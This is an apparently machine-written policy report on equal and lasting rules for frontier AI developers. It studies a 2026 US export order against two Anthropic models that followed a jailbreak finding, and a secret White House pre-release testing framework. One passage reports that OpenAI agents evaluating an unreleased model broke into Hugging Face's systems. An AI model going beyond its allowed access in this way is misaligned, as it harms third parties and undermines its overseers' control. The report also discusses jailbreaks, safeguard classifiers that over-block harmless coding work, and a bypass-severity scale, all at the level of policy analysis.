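# Effects of equal and lasting rules for frontier AI developers on security and competition

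## The case for equal and lasting rules, and how to test it

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Governments have begun to regulate these companies partly because a model that helps an engineer find and fix a software flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers" and for a "durable, transparent process" wherever government takes part in a model's release. It made the request in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the return of two models after the US government lifted an order that had kept them off the market for 18 days.

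The case for equal and lasting rules is about security. Cyber defenders, who find and fix software flaws and respond to attacks, cannot plan around a tool that may suddenly become unavailable. Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, give little protection if only some developers keep them. The case against is mostly about competition, since burdensome requirements favour firms that can afford to meet them. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation on 10 June, the news site Axios expected critics to say that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Both sides could be right, because a rule might make software safer and still leave fewer firms selling models.

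Anthropic supported stricter regulation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond the transparency laws the company had supported, and proposed technical testing for frontier models like the testing the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process". The company added that the standard behind the order would halt essentially all new releases if the government applied it to the whole industry. That remark suggests an argument for equal rules. A regulator that must apply a standard to every firm has a reason not to choose one that no firm can meet, because doing so would halt releases across the industry.

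### Equal between whom

Equal rules put the same duties on every developer whose models carry the same risk. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that a government agency hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that it neither favour nor burden a developer on grounds unrelated to test results or dangerous capabilities. The proposed duties apply to a company only if it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A smaller company that fell below both financial thresholds would therefore have no duties under the proposal, even if its model were equally capable.

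How much that gap matters depends on who can build a dangerous model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that rules should apply to companies based on their spending, rather than to particular models or uses. They estimated that five to ten US firms are at the frontier, which is few enough for a high spending threshold to cover most of the risk. The argument weakens if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models well behind the frontier, and they admitted they had no very good answer for that case.

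Treating open and closed models equally is harder. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters on company servers. A closed developer can block a request, watch for misuse or switch the model off, but an open developer can't do this to a copy on someone else's computer. The same duty can therefore be routine for a closed developer and impossible for an open one. If lawmakers respond by exempting open-weight models, restrictions on closed models may take a tool away from defenders while attackers keep an open equivalent. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit behind the June order.

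Rules can also be unequal across borders, even within the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that two states could adopt the same computation threshold but count differently, for instance on whether a failed training run adds to the total, so that a model is covered in only one of them. Differences between countries can also become an argument against regulating at all. Fortune (2026) quoted David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, who called a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that license drivers. Sacks predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, addresses a similar concern by recommending that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

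### How long a rule lasts

Durable rules stay in force across administrations and change only by a known procedure with notice. Voluntary agreements are the least durable rules. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but refers only vaguely to future laws. Companies can also rewrite their own promises. Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did, until the company dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026.

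An executive order has more force, because it directs federal agencies, but a president can revoke it with a signature. An agency rule takes longer to make and to undo, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. A statute lasts until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, has been in force since January 2026. But Congress can displace a state statute with federal law, which is called preemption. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's proposal.

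In the summer of 2026 the US government was regulating frontier AI through measures well short of legislation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described two rounds of improvised regulation, one over Anthropic's models and one over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before public release.

A lasting rule can become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from computation used while answering rather than from a larger training run. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Anthropic's framework includes a review of the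 coverage criteria at least once a year to keep the rule covering the right models, though each review makes the rule a little less certain.

Equality and durability are separate properties. For example, a president can issue an order that treats every developer alike and withdraw it within the month, while a legislature can pass a law that burdens one kind of firm for decades.

### Why equality might help security

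In a simple example of this reasoning, firms A and B each decide whether to keep safeguards or cut them to release sooner and refuse fewer customers. The table lists A's earnings first and B's second, and the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A cuts safeguards | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 12 by cutting its own and 10 by keeping them. If B cuts, A earns 8 by cutting and 6 by keeping. Cutting pays more either way, and B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 8 when they could have had 10. Suppose the government imposes a fine of 3 on any firm that cuts. Cutting then earns 9 if the rival keeps its safeguards and 5 if it cuts, while keeping still earns 10 and 6, so both firms keep their safeguards.

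If the fine applies to A alone, A keeps its safeguards and earns 6, while B cuts its safeguards and earns 12. A is worse off than with no rule, and an attacker who wants a model without safeguards can go to B. Enforcement also matters, because a firm gains 2 by cutting, so a fine of 3 deters it only if it expects the government to catch it more than two-thirds of the time.

Some developers have described their own position in similar terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the February change to a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It now promises certain delays only under stated conditions, such as strong evidence that all competitors at its level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk.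 OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after publicly confirming that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, with misuse depending on the safeguards each puts in place.

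There is some experimental support too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a repeated race. Safe development moved a player forward one step a round. Unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps but carried a growing private risk of a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, reports that a safe round earned 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe round earned 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. Among 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though that effect was statistically weaker.

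This fits the case for covering both firms. But the finding came from exploratory analysis, after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. One hypothesis was that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but behaviour did not differ significantly between maximums of 60% and 90%. A possible setback differs from a certain fine, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a larger penalty alone changes conduct.

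The example also partly assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that a firm gains by cutting safety when its rivals do not. Customers might punish a careless firm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally pushed the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, however, could invest too little, because it did not collect the full value of the safety it provided. Frontier developers are mostly in the supplier's position.

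Firms may also hold back out of fear for themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analysed two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when that risk is low. When it is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not, and at levels in between, either can persist. The table gives a similar result if the only firm to cut safeguards earns 9 instead of 12. Each firm then does best by matching its rival, and mainly needs a rule to assure it that the rival will keep its safeguards. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, which is a reason to value disclosure even where fines are unnecessary.

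### Why durability might help defenders

Again the numbers are only illustrative. A hospital's security team would pay 100 to adopt a model that finds flaws in its software, counting staff training and the work of connecting it to the hospital's systems. The tool is worth 20 a month for 12 months. With certain access the total is 240, and the team gains 140 after its costs. Now let access have a 20% chance of ending each month after the first, with no return. The chance of still having the tool is 80% in the second month, 64% in the third and about 9% in the twelfth. The expected total is

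20 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹) ≈ 93,

which is less than the 100 it costs to start. A team that goes by expected value does not adopt the tool, and its software stays unexamined even if the government never interrupts access at all.

Two months' notice before access ends is enough to make adoption worthwhile again. With the same 20% monthly chance of an announcement, the expected total rises to about 129. A process can therefore be durable without a guarantee that access will never end.

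However, the sum leaves out the effect on attackers. If they use the same model and have no substitute, an interruption would set them back too. A government that discovers a serious danger will also not want to wait two months. For such cases, Anthropic's framework allows provisional measures against imminent catastrophic risks. These measures would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. The example is also weaker if the defender can switch models, since a team that could move to a rival product in a week would lose far less.

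### Why equal duties can weigh unequally

Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule and prove that it has done so. Part of it is fixed. For example, lawyers and engineers need about as much time to write a safety framework for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. When the same rule applies to every firm, this fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. An illustrative fixed cost of $5 million a year would be 5% of revenue for a firm that earns $100 million, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

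The usual remedy is a size threshold, a level of revenue, computation or staff above which a duty applies. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) limited its proposed duties to the largest systems and developers. The trade news site PPC Land reported the suggested cutoffs as roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. By June 2026 the revenue cutoff in Anthropic's proposals had risen to $500 million. At the illustrative cost of $5 million, this increase reduces the burden on a firm just over the cutoff from 5% of revenue to 1%. However, a firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue still takes on the full $5 million of cost for $2 million of extra revenue.

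Ball and Ramakrishnan expected a high threshold to spare start-ups and reduce pressure towards market concentration. But an exempt firm is like B in the two-firm example when only A faces the fine. If the exempt firm's models are much weaker than the leaders', the exemption does little harm. If they are nearly as capable, it protects competition by leaving open the gap that equal rules were meant to close. Neither arithmetic nor a developer's account of its own motives can establish which case describes the real market.

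Five cases from AI so far can help test the argument: the June order, an unpublished White House testing framework, state laws, proposals for a federal standard, and European law. Four older sectors (critical infrastructure, aviation, medicine and nuclear power) have had safety rules for much longer. The same questions apply to each case and sector.

A test of the rule has to establish which firms it covered, which firms a threshold, an exemption or a border left out, and whether the excluded firms' products carried the same risk as those of the covered firms.

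A test should measure how long a rule lasted and how it changed, because a statute that regulators reinterpret every year may give less certainty than its legal form suggests.

Accidents, breaches and the speed of repairs are better evidence of a rule's effect on security than completed paperwork, but they need to be compared with what would probably have happened without the rule.

Signs that the rules have harmed smaller firms include fewer new entrants, more closures, acquisitions by larger rivals and delayed products. A high compliance bill alone does not show harm, because a firm may absorb the cost or pass it on to customers who value the assurance.

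## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had applied so far. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's most capable models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and by that night no customer anywhere could use either.

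### From release to return

The order followed a test in which researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a bypass, or jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. Jassy then spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies, were a concern. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

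On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Anthropic did not, and a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. The company had taken both models offline by about 10 pm. Its senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but left those on Fable 5 in place, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. After the controls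 ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

### How a licence requirement shut out everyone

Lutnick sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell a single company, in private, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published proposal or public comments. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026).

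Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as, for example, a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Chicago. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many customers had also built the models into their own software, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a system might break the rule if it automatically passed on a foreign employee's request. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic suspended access for all users.

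In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said he thought officials had meant all along to block Americans too. This is a guess about motive, but American defenders lost access either way.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent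 for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person.

It is doubtful that either ground covers use of a model over the internet. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Three older advisory opinions, still on the bureau's website in June, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing rules did not cover it.

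The government's best reply is that access to a model can leak some of its underlying technology through distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. But under the same export rules, giving a foreigner in the US a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, partly because answers that help an attacker might themselves count as controlled technology. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

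Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied acting on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless", and Anthropic and its rivals had to guess what would trigger another. The order was legally binding but far from a durable rule, because one department imposed it within a day of hearing about the problem and could remove it just as quickly.

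### Two accounts of the risk

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), presidential adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call had included no details of the problem, only a demand to withdraw the model, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. These accounts may be compatible, because a company can decline to withdraw a product but still be willing to repair it.

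The government had other reasons for distrust. It had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected.

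There is more evidence on the technical dispute. Anthropic found in its tests that three less capable models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws described in Amazon's report. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. All these models remained available while Fable 5 was offline. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive help and that the government had overreacted. Anthropic had shown her the report, so her review was not fully independent.

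The tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have obtained with more time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a bypass of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, then extended it to multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

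An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The order was consistent with equal rules if the danger is what a model could do should its safeguards fail completely, since only Anthropic had a model above that bar on the market. But if the danger is what this particular failure exposed, the government punished one company for something its competitors were selling without restriction.

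### What defenders lost

Project Glasswing began in April with 12 partners, all US technology or financial firms, and soon added about 40 software companies. The partners used Mythos Preview, an earlier model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, which brought the total to roughly 200 shortly before the order.

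Mozilla's Firefox team had used its access to Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it then fixed in one release, Stokel-Walker reported, while earlier work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had turned up 22 security-sensitive bugs. The two counts aren't a controlled comparison, since the team may have searched harder the second time. It is unclear whether partners kept Mythos Preview during the shutdown. Anthropic wrote that the order would not affect its other models, but Axios described partners' access to both versions of Mythos in the past tense.

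Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that other models already had the ability that had alarmed the government. They also wanted future rules to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process. Defense One (2026) quoted their request for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", which is similar to the notice period that made adoption worthwhile for the hospital in the earlier example.

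Support grew quickly:

| Date in June | Signatories | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 14, evening | Over 40 | Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) |
| 15, morning | 54 | Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* |
| 15, evening | About 100 | Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* |
| 16 | Nearly 150 | Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) |
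| Undated | Over 300 | corsummit, a little-known website |

The letter also had critics within the profession. According to SC Media, Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, argued that the letter's statements contradicted each other and that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway because Glasswing was exclusive. The criticism has some merit, because if GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 can do the same work, a team that lost Fable 5 could switch to one of them and lose little. The signatories could answer that Fable 5 was better at tasks outside Amazon's small sample, but that advantage would also give the government more reason to worry about the model.

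The order could do longer-term harm even if the immediate loss was small. Security experts told Axios that developers who fear punishment might remove their models' ability to find flaws, although defenders already rely on it. Stamos thought the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

There seems to be no published measure of how many flaws defenders found or fixed during the 18 days. Earlier figures suggest that repairs to open-source software may not have slowed much. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but only 97 had confirmed patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Almost 1,500 therefore remained to work through, even without new discoveries. Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Many suspected flaws also needed checking,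 and analysts had by then confirmed 1,726 of 6,202 suspected serious flaws in open-source projects as real (The Hacker News, 2026). The pause could have done more harm to companies that, like Mozilla, repair their own code quickly.

### The price of the settlement

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic tightened the model's safeguards. The company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. This safety margin was already much larger at launch than for any earlier Anthropic model, and security professionals had joked about it.

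During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but gave no error rate. It said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that rival models could also do. If so, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful to defenders and did little to stop attackers, who could use another model.

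Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after the company agreed to proactively detect and address security risks. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers could not tell from the settlement how to avoid a similar order.

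### How severe was the bypass?

A shared scale for rating bypasses might have shortened the argument. After the order, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The rating adds up scores on four criteria, applied roughly here to Amazon's finding.

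| Criterion | What it measures | On Anthropic's evidence | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, since weaker models found the same flaws | High, since it opened Mythos-level abilities |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | Low | Possibly high |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | Unclear from one demonstration | Possibly high |
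| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | Probably high, since several companies reported a bypass | Probably high |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so on Anthropic's evidence the finding is CJS-0. On the administration's account, it could be high or critical. The scale can't settle which account is right, but it narrows most of the dispute to whether the bypass let an attacker do something that other available tools could not. Evaluators could answer much of that by running the same tasks on several models. CNAS recommended that government evaluators do this for every newly reported bypass, and proposed a similar four-part scale that also considers whether a bypass works only in a single exchange or throughout a long autonomous task.

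Anthropic's scale has a weakness relevant to equal rules because it measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A bypass that helped a model find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for old flaws, but if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, that model's abilities also become widely available, and bypasses of other developers' models score as less severe. The scale therefore works best alongside a rule that holds all developers to a minimum level of protection.

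### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic's claim that the government's standard would stop essentially all new releases is hard to test, because Lutnick's letter did not state a standard. Officials' comments suggest several possible standards.

If any bypass is enough to remove a model, Anthropic was right. A model learns from examples roughly where to refuse, and CNAS explained that no set of examples can define that boundary perfectly. In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing, and the model was still on sale in June.

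The official who spoke to Axios described a narrower standard: models at the level of Mythos or above need to go through the administration. In June this standard would have stopped Anthropic's two releases without affecting existing rivals, but it would affect more companies as they caught up. Mayer Brown reported that another developer announced on 26 June that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

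Sacks objected more specifically to a known bypass that the company would not fix. A developer can meet a standard of fixing known bypasses, and Anthropic did so within 18 days by blocking one technique. The government seems to have settled for a similar standard, because it lifted the controls even though Anthropic still expected people to find other bypasses.

Equal treatment would badly hurt defenders only under the strictest of these standards. During the shutdown, security teams could turn to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 because the order did not cover those models. An equal ban on every model with a known bypass would have removed them too, and defenders would have had to rely on open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7, which no US order can recall. Regulators might hesitate to go that far, but defenders would depend on that restraint. Equal treatment helps defenders only if a useful model can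 meet the standard.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Earlier in 2026, the government had taken another measure against Anthropic alone. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No US business had received that label before, according to Herrera and Nolan. The label barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

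The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk affected far fewer customers than the export order, but it has lasted much longer. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

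Sacks denied that the export order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. But Rozenshtein noted that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. A published standard for all developers would have let a court or a competitor check whether the government had treated Anthropic like any other company, though it would not have changed what officials thought of Anthropic.

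## The unpublished White House framework for testing models

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed an order for a gentler process in which developers would voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release. Officials finished the detailed rules, known as the framework, at the end of July. They have kept the text secret and excluded open-weight models from the process.

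### The order of 2 June

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to design the framework.

The clearinghouse, which the government calls GOLD EAGLE, deals with duplicate reports of software flaws. Several companies may scan the same program with AI and report the same flaw, leaving a volunteer to sort out the duplicates. Under the order, the Treasury Department works with security agencies and willing companies to coordinate the scanning, check that flaws are real and decide which to repair first. This could help defenders as much as early access to models, since checking and repair were already the bottleneck for Anthropic's partners by May. But Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that sued for the framework's text, noted in its complaint that the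 government thought the clearinghouse needed certain statutory protections. Congress had until 30 September to decide whether to renew them, unless it extended the deadline.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days of government access, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners get the model first.

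Trump's order does not authorise any mandatory licence. It also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took 60 days instead of 30.

### How a review works

After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models the framework covers. The director bases the decision on a classified benchmark of hacking abilities and a classified threshold, which officials share with developers "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

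People briefed on the framework gave reporters a different description of a covered model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either term. Perhaps the NSA's threshold serves as the definition in practice.

Officials encouraged developers to submit models that are as close to release as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees, apparently including the developer's own, have limited access. Officials from several parts of government carry out the review.

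Testing a nearly finished model can miss dangers that begin before release. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that OpenAI's researchers traced the breach to early May and to agents evaluating an unreleased model. A review just before launch would probably have come too late to prevent the breach.

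Developers have to submit their models without knowing what the government will do after a bad result. Trump's order gives officials no new power to block a release, and reporters who described the framework mentioned no penalty or appeal. The government can ask for a smaller launch, as it did with OpenAI, or use other laws, as it did with Anthropic.

### Still secret in November

The White House confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act four days later and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

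The framework's text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government refused to release the documents on 30 October, despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

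The government's refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarised in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the programme. The other 28 are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

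In August the White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified information and warned of "grave damage to national security" if the records came out.

According to the index, officials were clearing trusted partners from 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still doing so on 17 September. They worked from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence, which probably favours organisations that already buy from a frontier developer. Trump's order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better access to such tools, but officials have published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

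### Why developers treat the review as a licence

Lawyers doubted from the start that developers could freely decline to participate. Mondaq's article warned that participation might be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the framework as "voluntary in form" but noted the substantial institutions behind it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

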